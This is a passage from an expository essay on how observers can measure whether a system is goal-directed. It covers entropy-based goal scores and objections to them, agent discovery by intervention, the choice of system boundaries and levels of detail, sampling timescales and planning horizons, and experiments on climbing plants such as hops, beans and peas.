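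Comparing a goal with chance also means a high score does not rule out a simple mechanism. The broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, while a working one follows its dial. Suppose 20 and 23 are the only possible settings, and somebody turns the dial to each half the time.

| Candidate goal | Broken thermostat | Working thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room at 20 degrees | 0.69 | 0 |
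| Room matches the dial | 0 | 0.69 |

Each thermostat gets the maximum score for one goal and zero for the other. An observer who only asks whether some goal fits would rate them as equally goal-directed, and an observer who leaves the dial out of the model would rate the broken thermostat higher. The rule "it always chooses 20" predicts the broken thermostat's behavior as well as a goal does, but the measure doesn't include that comparison.

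MacDermott and colleagues say that the score depends on which variables the observer includes. If candidate goals can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This resembles McGregor and colleagues' theorem, in which every deterministic policy has a goal that specifies it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose variables that leave the actions out, such as the system's position on the grid. If the observer overlooks a variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and don't take a low score as proof that there is none.

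### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition fails in some simple cases. In a maze without cheese, no path is better than another, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

The formula instead gives a score of zero if nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese. All policies are then equally successful, and the comparison includes only the most random of them, which is pure chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a maze, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true only in the sense that there is equally little evidence that each behavior is directed toward the cheese.

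The example shows a limitation of the formula, which uses the actual maze rather than the maze as the mouse imagines it. If a hungry mouse searches every corner because it wrongly believes there is cheese, the formula gives it no credit for the search. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes proofs that such gaps between an agent's beliefs and the world strictly limit what observers can infer about the agent's goals.

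Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer formalizes the case. If the supposed goal is only to reach the hole, the argument about the missing cheese applies again and the score is zero. If the goal is to reach it by the left-hand path, the mouse's choices matter and the score can be positive. Because these are different goals, we shouldn't expect them to have the same score.

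### Two mice

Another objection is that the measure does not allow loops in the causal diagram. A loop arises when two mice move at the same time and each can see what the other decides, because each decision then depends on the other. If the mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

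The causal loop between the two mice depends partly on the sampling interval. Neither mouse can react to a decision before it happens, so in a fast enough record, one starts to turn, the other responds a moment later, and the first responds to that. The causes then run forward in time without a loop. An observer who wants to score only one mouse can also treat the other as part of the environment and record how it reacts.

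Both solutions have drawbacks. A faster record contains many more decisions to analyze. And if the second mouse would learn to respond differently to a changed opponent, its past reactions are a poor guide to what would happen under the other policies the measure has to consider. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their method may be impractical for large problems, though a quantity that is hard to compute may still have a definite value.

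### Which cheese?

The hardest of these objections to answer is about grain. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could distinguish a goal, such as eating cheese, from the same goal with an added condition, such as eating a particular piece of cheese.

A score can't always identify a system's goal. Two goals that predict the same decisions get the same score, and on the cliff grid the narrower goal scored higher than the one the policy was optimal for. An experimenter could block the nearest goal squares and see whether the agent goes to the others. If it does, only the wider goal predicts the new behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the usual circumstances, but leave this to later work. Some conditions will always remain untested, so an observer should report the goal only as precisely as the experiments justify.

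### Searching the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into categories. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same thing.

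This experiment is weak evidence about goals. A network that only sorts points has a task, but no preference about what happens in the world. The information about the task must also be in the weights, because the weights and the network's design together determine what the network does. Anyone could recover that information by giving each network points from both tasks and seeing which ones it sorts correctly. The experiment shows that two types of classifier failed to identify the task from raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifiers may be at fault, though they think there is a deeper reason. Either way, the result does not count against a measure that uses only behavior.

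### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score is not objective. They base this partly on Dennett's view, which they argue allows several interpretations to be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They add that researchers who probe for intentional behavior will of course find it.

This measure can easily come out at zero, as it does for the working thermostat when the candidate goal is a room at 20 degrees, so that last claim is wrong about it. They are right that the score describes a relation between a system and a model. But, as with the disturbance test, the score is fixed once observers agree on the environment, the options and the candidate goals, so someone who reports 0.37 for a mouse that chooses the cheese 60 percent of the time has made a mistake.

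*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly responds to the worry that goals are only interpretations by saying that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. It adds that a high score shows only that a system behaves as if it were maximizing some function, not that the function is the system's own. In a forum post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues themselves accept that whether a system has agency depends on the frame. A man whose sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that contains only his sprinkler and his lawn, though he can still walk around his garden.

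Rajcic and Søgaard's argument implies that no single number represents how goal-directed a mouse is. They are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases. Observers can also test some of those assumptions against each other, as long as they are predicting the same record. The switching agent beat the agent with one lasting goal in such a test. But a model that predicts whether a mouse turns left or right and one that predicts every step it takes are predicting different things, so a higher score for one does not make it the better description of the mouse.

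## Choosing the system's boundary and the level of detail

Before applying any of the three tests, someone must separate the system from its surroundings and choose a level of detail for describing it. A mouse can score 0.37 nats only after an observer has decided where the mouse ends and which of its movements count as decisions. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable and arbitrary.

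### Four conditions and four choices

They support this by going through the four conditions for agency that they take from Barandiaran and colleagues.

The first condition is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, we might count the stick as part of the person or the surroundings. Similarly, an observer could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the best policy for the program may depend on that choice.

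An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not, because the energy came from the ball. Where an action starts, however, depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. The third condition is having a goal, and to apply it the observer needs some principle that excludes trivial goals, such as a rock's "goal" of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

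The last condition is adaptation. A thermostat's output adapts to the temperature, but its rule never changes, so someone who counts only a change of rule as adaptation would say the thermostat doesn't adapt.

This philosophical argument gives good reason to think that a verdict needs a frame, but it does not prove that sensible frames give different verdicts. A dog digging for a bone meets all four conditions whether or not we count its collar as part of the dog. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a suitable principle. If it is, calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" is too strong.

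### Where the lost information goes

Samengo argues from physics that goals depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many different starting points, so someone who sees only the end can't work out the start. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so someone with a complete description of the end could always work out the start. The missing information must have gone into something the observer isn't tracking.

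Suppose her gas has four molecules, and we record only whether each is in the left or the right chamber. At the start there are 16 possible arrangements, so the gas has an entropy of 4 bits. The demon lets molecules pass only to the left and records where each one came from. At the end, all four are on the left, which is a single arrangement with zero entropy. If the system is the gas alone, its entropy has fallen by 4 bits.

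If the system includes both the gas and the demon, the system's entropy has not fallen. The demon's memory began blank and now holds one of 16 possible records, so the combined system has as many possible states at the end as at the start. By Samengo's criterion, the gas has a goal when the demon is outside the boundary, but the combined system does not.

The demon can't repeat this forever, because its memory fills up. Erasing the memory takes energy and moves the information into the surroundings as heat. Samengo concludes that anything that steadily pursues goals must take in order and get rid of disorder, as an animal takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. She adds that plants seem to grow partly because we define a plant as what grows every spring and exclude the dirt on the ground every autumn.

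The physics is sound, but Samengo also claims the converse, that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. That includes a cup of coffee, which cools to room temperature however hot it starts. She accepts that people don't ascribe goals to all such systems. She thinks they do so only when the source of the order is not evident or would take too many resources to represent.

Moving the demon inside the boundary leaves some evidence of a goal. Someone who treats the gas and the demon as one system can still see that the molecules end up on the left from all 16 starting arrangements. The total entropy stays the same, but the entropy of the molecules' positions falls. The verdict therefore depends on which variables the observer tracks as well as on the boundary.

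Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, also links agency to what a description leaves out. A gas heats up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. Someone interested only in the gas can call either one the agent and ignore what caused it to act. But Rovelli distinguishes a case like a meteorite hitting the Moon, where we simply ignore the causes, from that of a person, whose inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Ignoring where the meteorite came from doesn't give it a goal, so an incomplete description is not enough to show that a system has one.

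### Changing what an action does

A more practical approach is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it acts differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

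Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If it goes left, its chance is 30 percent. The test has four steps:

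1. Choose the variables, here the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a rule that governs it: how the mouse decides, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese tends to be.
2. Change one rule at a time, and see whether any other rule changes in response. The mouse needs enough trials to learn about each change. If it now slips three quarters of the time, for example, it should start going left.
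3. Make the mouse's choice ineffective, for instance by putting it in a random square whatever it does. If it no longer responds to changes in the ice or the cheese, it had been responding because of what its choices brought about.
4. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and it stops caring how slippery the ice is, then its position was only a means to the cheese.

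Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the agents and their goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can alter every rule. It can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as one agent.

A thermostat can pass the disturbance test and fail this one. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because designers who knew the heater would cool the room would have built a different thermostat. They say much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning.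 The program's policy is fixed after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

These results are consistent, because the thermostat can correct for an open window but not for a reversed heater. An observer who says which of these changes they made has reported a fact about the thermostat, whether or not they say it has a goal.

### Adding and leaving out variables

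The result for the mouse depends on what the observer records.

| Variables recorded | What the test finds |
| --- | --- |
| Choice, position and cheese | An agent that wants cheese |
| Choice and position | An agent that wants to be in the right-hand square |
| Choice only | No agent |

If the goal is missing from the model, its direct causes take its place, so the mouse appears to care about its position for its own sake. If the model contains none of the effects of the mouse's choice, the test cannot find an agent. Leaving out a variable can also change what counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. In a model without the blueprint, the decision is which thermometer to produce.

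Merging a model's variables can change the number of agents the test finds. In one common design for a learning program, a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses these predictions to choose an action. In a detailed model of this program, the test finds two agents. The actor's goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model, with only the action, its result and the reward, has a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

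They reject a model in which the critic is an agent but the actor is just a mechanism, though it seems reasonable at first. That model wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward. Experiments would expose the mistake, because the actor changes its behavior when the link between its choices and the critic's ratings changes. The question of how many agents there are can therefore have more than one right answer, as well as wrong ones.

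For such experiments, Kenton and colleagues advise observers to use only variables that they clearly know how to measure and change. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) points out that averages often fail this requirement, because there are many ways to change an average. Suppose a house has two rooms of equal size, with a thermostat in the living room only. Warming the living room by two degrees raises the average temperature by one degree, and the furnace may turn off. Warming the bedroom by two degrees raises the average just as much, but the furnace keeps running. An observer therefore can't determine whether the heating responds to the average temperature without specifying how to change the average.

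### Comparing levels of detail

Physicists face a similar choice when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of the positions of its molecules. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that such a description can't be purely subjective, since an ice cube melts regardless of what anyone knows about it. It can't be purely objective either, because physicists successfully describe the same fluid at several levels.

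One solution is to let the observer choose what to measure, then group together all past records that lead to the same forecast of future measurements. For any given set of measurements, only one coarsest grouping loses no predictive information, so the choice of measurements determines the best grouping.

They also propose comparing how much a description predicts with how much the observer has to remember to predict it. Suppose someone keeps an hourly log of a furnace and a hall light. The furnace always alternates between an hour on and an hour off. The light is in the same state as an hour earlier 60 percent of the time, independently of the furnace. Each state takes one bit to remember, but the furnace's provides a full bit of information about its future, while the light's provides only 0.03 bits. Logging both therefore gives 1.03 bits of prediction for 2 bits of memory, or about half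 a bit of prediction per bit of memory. Leaving out the light nearly doubles this ratio. But a log of the furnace is useless to an observer who wants to predict the light, so this method can compare levels only after somebody has decided what is worth predicting.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) uses a related method to compare levels by how reliable cause and effect are at each. The method uses two quantities that run from 0 to 1. Determinism is high when each state of a system reliably leads to a particular next state, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. A level's score is determinism plus specificity, minus 1.

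A loose switch might have four detailed states in which it is up and four in which it is down. At each moment it jiggles at random among the four states of its current position, but never flips by itself.

| Description of the switch | Determinism | Specificity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight detailed states | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Up" and "down" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups, each with two up states and two down states | 0 | 1 | 0 |

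The last two descriptions are equally coarse, but only one captures everything predictable about the switch. An observer who used the other, with the mixed groups, would think the switch behaved at random.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to every way of grouping a system's states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the paper describes a grouping chosen at random as often "junk". In one six-state system, the full description scores 0.63. One grouping lowers the score to 0.13, and another, which sorts the states into suitable pairs, raises it to 0.84. Jansma and Hoel keep only the levels that score higher than every finer level leading up to them, and reject the relativist view that no level is privileged.

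### Objections to causal emergence

Critics have questioned the source of the coarser level's advantage. An earlier version of the theory used effective information, which is the amount of information the present state gives about the next when an experimenter puts the system into each state equally often. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) reports that describing an eight-state system more coarsely raised its effective information by 0.45 bits.

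To see how such a gain can arise, suppose that seven of a system's eight states lead at random to one another and the eighth leads only to itself. If an experimenter tries all eight equally often, the present state gives about 0.54 bits of information about the next. If the experimenter groups the seven into one state and tries the group and the eighth state equally often, the figure rises to 1 bit. But if the experimenter tries the group seven times as often as the eighth state, as in the detailed experiment, the figure returns to about 0.54 bits, so the whole gain came from changing how often each state was tried.

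The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the related criticism that there is no such gain when states are weighted by how often they naturally occur. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes this for overall effective information, but finds that coarser levels still score higher on other measures of causation, even with these weights.

Hoel's newer score also rises in the example of the seven states, from 0.18 to 0.54, without any change in the weights. The score is effective information divided by the number of bits it takes to name a state, which is three for eight states and one for two. The observer learns exactly as much about what happens next from the coarse description, but in fewer bits. That supports an objection by the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, described in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), that Hoel's theory is about better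 causal explanations and does not reveal new causal powers. A better explanation may be enough for an observer who only has to choose a grain.

The method is also hard to use on real systems. Jansma and Hoel assume that the observer already knows every transition probability at the finest level, and the number of possible groupings soon becomes too large to search. A high score may not be enough. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), a usable coarse description must reproduce the system's behavior at its own level, and each coarse state must be a good substitute for the detailed states it summarizes. For example, a daily average temperature is a poor substitute if it hides large swings.

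A high score also doesn't show that a system has a goal. The loose switch gets a perfect score but isn't trying to do anything. Hoel's method can help an observer choose a level, but the observer still has to test for goals at that level.

### Finding the boundary from the data

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) try to find boundaries without deciding in advance what counts as an organism. They look for collections of parts that carry information from their own past into their future. They measure a candidate's autonomy by how much information its present state contains about its next state, and its non-closure by how much more information the surroundings add. The observer starts with a small candidate and adds variables as long as doing so improves the prediction of its future. For example, adding an animal's metabolism to a record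 of its movements probably improves the prediction, while adding a second animal's limbs probably doesn't.

The observer needs both measures. Autonomy never falls as a system grows, so someone who looked only at autonomy might never stop adding to the system. If a furnace does whatever its thermostat signaled a minute earlier, including the thermostat raises autonomy, and it also reduces non-closure as long as the thermostat doesn't bring in more outside influence than it accounts for. Including a neighbor's separate heating system also raises autonomy, because the enlarged system predicts two houses' heating instead of one, but it doesn't reduce the first furnace's dependence on its surroundings.

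Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to find the best variables to begin with, and that the patterns they look for may not show up on a very short or very long timescale. They hope their procedure will itself provide evidence for some choices over others.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, also points out that if a candidate is a fixed set of variables, the method can't follow an individual that gradually replaces its parts or splits in two. In his own method, which works on grids of cells like the Game of Life, he changes the contents of a region and sees where the effects appear later. This distinguishes even exact copies, because disturbing one copy need not affect the other. He calls a region autonomous if changes inside it carry over in full to some later region, while changes in the ring of cells around it have almost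 no effect there.

Doubrovinski then examines a rule under which a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbors are on now. Every pattern on this grid eventually produces copies of itself that travel outward. For a four-by-four square, the surrounding ring's influence on one of the outgoing regions was zero at step 8, 12 bits at step 9, and zero again at step 16. The square therefore has a clean boundary only at isolated moments. He proves that the same is true of every other region of that shape, whatever pattern is on the grid, so an observer has no more reason to pick out one square as an individual than the square next to it.

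How arbitrary a boundary is depends partly on the system. Boundaries in this particular grid are arbitrary, but Doubrovinski suggests that a region would stand out if it had a membrane that the system repaired after damage. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise tie an organism's goals to the difference between events that preserve its organization and events that lead to its breakdown. An observer can still draw a line through the middle of a cell, but the cell won't repair that line as it does its membrane.

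### A comparison with velocity

The velocity of a suitcase on a train is also relative, but it is not a matter of opinion. If the train passes a platform at 100 kilometers per hour while the suitcase slides forward along the rack at 5, the suitcase is moving at 105 relative to the platform, and anyone there who measures 90 has made a mistake. Physicists can convert the suitcase's velocity relative to the train into its velocity relative to the platform, and everyone agrees on whether it hits the end of the rack.

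Some of this carries over to goals. Once an observer decides to record only the mouse's choice and position, the test has a definite result. In simple cases, observers can also convert between frames. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the position replaces it as the goal. Observers who draw different boundaries around Samengo's gas still agree that the molecules end up on the left. For goals in general, though, nobody has a conversion rule as complete as the one for velocity, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically.

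There is often a reason to prefer one boundary or grain over another, whereas physics gives no reason to prefer the passengers' frame or the platform's, because the laws of motion work equally well in both. "Up" and "down" describe the loose switch far better than groups that mix the two, and someone who could find a goal only by using mixed groups should doubt that the switch has one. An observer can check whether an apparent goal depends on such a choice by moving the boundary a little or regrouping the states in other sensible ways. If the person with the stick seems to be looking for a doorway whether or not the stick counts as part of the person, the observer doesn't have to settle where the person ends.

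## Choosing how often and how long to watch, with plants as the slow case

After deciding where a system's boundaries lie, an observer still has to choose how often to look at it and for how long. A poor choice can hide a correction or make a faint tendency look like determination. This is easiest to see in made-up systems, because their behavior is not in dispute.

### A slow correction

Suppose a quantity has a target value. At each step it closes one thousandth of its gap to the target, and a random jolt with a standard deviation of 1 moves it up or down. An observer pushes it 100 units away from the target and measures how far it comes back.

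| Steps after the push | Average return | Noise (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 22 |

After 10 steps the quantity looks aimless, because in 38 percent of trials it is further from the target than it was right after the push. After 1,000 steps the return is three times as large as the noise. With the same jolts but no pull toward a target, a quantity would come back that far only about 2 percent of the time, so a single trial of this length is fairly good evidence of correction.

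The observer who stopped after 10 steps missed evidence that was there. Repeating the short trial 90 times would reduce the uncertainty in the average return to a third of a unit, so a return of 1 unit would stand out. But that takes 900 steps, which saves hardly any time. A push of 1,000 units would save time, since the quantity would come back about 10 units in 10 steps, but a real system may break or respond differently when pushed ten times as hard.

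An observer who looks too seldom can't see the correction happen. If readings are 5,000 steps apart, less than 1 unit of a 100-unit push is left by the next reading, even if the push came right after the last one. The readings look like scatter around a fixed value. They still give some evidence that something holds the quantity in place, because without a pull the jolts would typically carry it about 70 units between readings and about 700 units over a hundred readings. But the observer can't tell whether the quantity comes back slowly, comes back at once, or takes a fresh random value every time. To tell these apart, the observer could read the quantity every hundred steps or so for several thousand steps.

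### A weak drift

Suppose a walker steps right 51 percent of the time and left otherwise. If the candidate goal is to go right, each step scores 0.51 ln 0.51 + 0.49 ln 0.49 + ln 2, or 0.0002 nats. Over 10,000 steps the total is 2.0 nats, which multiplies the odds in favor of a rightward preference by about 7.

Another observer records only whether the walker is to the right or left of its starting point after 10,000 steps. On average it is 200 steps to the right, with a standard deviation of 100, so it ends up on the right about 98 percent of the time. This one observation scores 0.58 nats, nearly 3,000 times as much as a single step, but the full record of those 10,000 steps holds 2.0 nats. With 40,000 steps per observation, the walker ends up on the right almost every time and the score reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats, while the full record holds 8.0.

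Coarse sampling raises the score per observation because each observation covers more steps, but it adds no evidence. How much evidence it loses depends on what the observer records. An observer who knows the steps are independent and records the net distance, rather than only its direction, keeps all 2.0 nats.

Drift alone doesn't show a goal, since a cork on a slow stream drifts too. If someone carries the walker 500 steps to the left, it still steps right 51 percent of the time, and on average it stays 500 steps behind where it would have been. The quantity in the first example recovers from such a shift, because the pull on it grows with its distance from the target. Another check is to turn the walker around. If it then drifts left, the drift comes from its gait and not from trying to reach something on the right.

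### How far ahead the system looks

The time horizon that an observer assumes can also change the inferred goal. Gianoli (2015), in *The behavioural ecology of climbing plants*, describes a tropical climber, *Monstera tenuis*, whose seedlings grow toward the dark. This usually leads them to a tree, and they then grow toward the light. An observer who assumes that a seedling takes only the next few days into account would conclude that it wants darkness. An observer who assumes a horizon of months could conclude that it wants light and grows toward darkness as a means of reaching it. Both goals predict the same growth until the seedling reaches a tree, so an observer who stops watching before then cannot choose between them.

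Conversely, systems with the same goal can behave differently because their planning horizons differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* gives a medical example in which a doctor who weans a patient more aggressively gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. An observer who assumed all doctors look equally far ahead might wrongly conclude that this one had a different goal.

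Assuming a long horizon makes it easier to explain almost any behavior. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this by counting policies. Suppose we know which move gives the largest immediate reward in each square of a maze. A mouse that ignores the future has one best policy, which is to make those moves. A mouse that looks further ahead may give up an immediate reward for a later one, so more policies could be best, depending on the later rewards. In a maze with four squares and three possible moves in each, the paper's formula gives at least 32 such policies, out of 81, for a mouse with a very long horizon. An observer with little data can then fit the mouse's accidental moves as well as its preferences.

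The paper proves that the error in the resulting policy stays below a limit with two parts. One part grows as the assumed horizon gets longer and shrinks as data accumulate. The other comes from planning over too short a horizon and disappears when the assumed horizon equals the true one. A horizon shorter than the true one can therefore give better predictions. In experiments on four grid tasks, a shorter horizon did better for every amount of data. The simulated expert in these tasks had a discount factor of 0.99, so it looked roughly 100 steps ahead. The researchers picked the horizon by testing 20 discount factors on a fifth of the data, which they had held back. An observer could do the same with records of an animal.

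An observer can predict behavior well and still infer the wrong goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the assumed link between goals and behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a stronger result, that the many methods unable to detect a certain kind of bonus are not robust to any error in the discount factor, however small.

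The undetectable bonuses are ones that cancel out. Suppose a mouse gets 900 points for entering a certain square and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If its discount factor is 0.9, the loss is worth 0.9 × 1,000, or 900 points, when the mouse enters, so the bonus and penalty cancel and the mouse behaves as if neither existed. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 therefore can't rule them out. But if the mouse's real discount factor is 0.89, the loss is worth only 890, and each visit to the square nets the mouse 10 points. It might well prefer the square to a piece of cheese worth 5. With a larger bonus and penalty, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

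An observer can reduce the danger by inferring the goal several times with different horizons. If the mouse seems to want cheese whether the observer assumes it looks ahead ten steps or a hundred, that part of the conclusion is fairly safe.

### Whether a system has its own clock

López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory of agency offers a reason why an observer shouldn't simply choose any timescale and accept whatever goal appears, at least for living things. In their theory, a living constraint is something like an enzyme or a membrane that channels what happens in the organism. Each constraint works only for a characteristic length of time, and other processes have to renew it before it fails. The organism stays alive only if this renewal keeps up with the decay, and the rate of decay doesn't depend on the observer.

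One definition of goal-directedness is "viability-biased maintenance", so an observer testing for it has to watch long enough to see parts wear out and be replaced. Someone who watches a cell for less time than its enzymes last would see chemistry but no maintenance. The made-up quantity that returns to its target also has its own timescale, since it takes about 1,000 steps to close most of a gap.

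This is a good reason to reject some timescales, but it doesn't select a single one, because in the theory each process has its own lag. A catalyst acts on one timescale, other processes make or repair it on another, and the organism senses and responds to its surroundings on still others. Someone studying digestion can treat an enzyme as fixed, but someone studying growth has to treat it as a product. López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that when they turn their diagrams into a statistical model, each variable records a "chosen" coarse-graining of some part of the organism. The observer still decides which processes to follow, even though the organism determines their speed.

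A characteristic time is also no sign of a goal, since even a pendulum has one. To count its swing as upkeep, López-Díaz and Gershenson would need to show that swinging helps maintain the pendulum.

### Darwin's hop

Climbing plants move on several timescales, all of them slow by human standards. *Decision Making in Plants* contrasts a potted cactus, which looks immobile, with bacteria, which look busy under a microscope. It argues that plants select between movements as bacteria do, but more slowly and mostly by growing. People tend to see less of a mind in things that move slowly, so their first impression of a vine is weak evidence about whether it has a goal.

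Darwin reported on more than a hundred species in *The Movements and Habits of Climbing Plants*. The young shoot of a hop bends to one side and travels round to every point of the compass, averaging 2 hours and 8 minutes per turn in hot weather. Someone who looked at it every two hours would think it was creeping backward, because each time it would be 22.5 degrees short of a full turn from where they last saw it.

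Darwin followed one section of a hop's stem day and night. The section made 37 turns in about five days and then stopped. Gianoli cites this as a possible case of a plant giving up its search for a support. But Darwin also reported that each section stops turning as it ages, and that the younger sections at the end of this shoot were still turning. So the hop seems to have given up only if the observer follows that one section instead of the whole shoot.

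Darwin used the language of goals. He kept a *Ceropegia*, another twining plant, on his study table, where its tip swept a circle more than five feet across "in search of some object round which to twine". But he explained the movement without mentioning searching. One side of the stem grows faster than the others, which bends the stem away from that side, and the zone of fast growth moves slowly around the stem. When the shoot hits a stick, the part beyond the stick keeps turning and winds around it, like the end of a rope that a man swings against a post. Darwin suspected the stems might also respond to touch, so he rubbed many of them hard and tied small forked twigs to others, with the fork pressing on one side. Neither had any effect.

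Darwin also put a tall stick in the way of the stiff lower part of the *Ceropegia*. The shoot slid up the stick, sprang away to the opposite side, then came around and slid up the stick again. He wrote that it looked "as if it were disgusted with its failure". He then showed that the creeping growth zone would produce this sequence.

A plant can make such turns, which botanists call nutation or circumnutation, even if it has no use for a support. *Plant nutation relies on steady propagation of spatially asymmetric growth pattern* studies the leaves of the star fruit tree, which swing back and forth once every 1.5 to 4 hours although the tree does not twine around anything. Turning is therefore poor evidence that a plant is looking for something. It would be better evidence if a support changed the plant's movement before the plant touched it.

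### Beans near a pole

In *The dynamics of plant nutation*, Raja, Silva and colleagues (2020) tested this with twenty common bean plants in ten matched pairs. One plant in each pair grew in a booth with a pole 30 centimeters away, and the other grew in a booth without a pole. A camera above each plant took a picture every minute until the plant with the pole touched it.

They measured the position of the shoot's tip in the films at three sampling rates, found the same main rhythm each time, and used the middle rate, which gave a reading every five minutes. Their figures imply that a turn took a little over 100 minutes, so each turn contained about 20 readings. (Darwin had timed a turn in the same species at 1 hour and 57 minutes.) They then divided the records into windows of 100 readings, or about eight hours. Shorter windows would have contained too little data for their statistics, and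 longer ones would have mixed stretches in which the plant moved differently.

The pole had no measurable effect on how far the movement departed from a smooth, regular swing (p = 0.23), but it made the movement more predictable (p < 0.03). The pole lowered the irregularity score by 0.027, from a starting level of about 0.50. The score also fell by 0.023 with each successive window, so a nearby pole made about as much difference as eight more hours of growth.

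Raja and colleagues also expected the movement to be more complex near a pole, meaning that some irregularity would remain after they removed the fastest fluctuations from the record. They found this in three of the six windows and at two of the levels of detail. But they chose those windows and levels by looking at graphs of the results and then tested them on the same data, so the finding is mainly a reason to run another experiment.

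Even the predictability result shows only that the pole affected the beans. A shoot can turn more regularly without getting closer to a pole, and the measure does not depend on which way the tip is heading.

### Peas reaching for supports

Pea plants climb with tendrils, thin organs that curl around whatever they touch. In *Flexible control of movement in plants*, Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019) photographed peas with two cameras every three minutes. Some plants had a wooden pole 12 centimeters away, some had none, and some had only a photograph of a pole on the wall of the growth chamber. The researchers treated the tips of two tendrils as a thumb and an index finger, and measured how fast the tips moved and how far apart they opened. The table gives the median for each group.

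| What the plant had nearby | Average speed (mm/min) | Top speed (mm/min) | Widest opening (mm) | Time of widest opening (% of movement) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.88 | 5.24 | 52 | 33 |
| Thin pole | 1.90 | 12.13 | 46 | 89 |
| Thick pole | 1.21 | 6.65 | 37 | 80 |
| Photograph of thin pole | 1.01 | 4.70 | 55 | 83 |
| Photograph of thick pole | 1.10 | 4.50 | 57 | 82 |

The tendrils moved about twice as fast near a thin pole as with no pole, and they opened less for a thick pole than for a thin one. Guerra and colleagues conclude that peas perceive a support and its thickness before touching it, and adjust their movement to match. They suggest that the plants might perceive the support by a kind of vision, by sensing chemicals in the air, or by echolocation.

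The speeds are the most convincing evidence, because all three groups without a real pole were slow. The timings are much weaker, partly because the percentages refer to different observation windows. For plants with a pole, the movement ended when the tendrils began to coil around it, while for plants with nothing nearby it ended just before the plant fell over. The percentages also differ widely between plants with nothing nearby (33 percent) and plants with a photograph (more than 80 percent), though neither had anything to climb.

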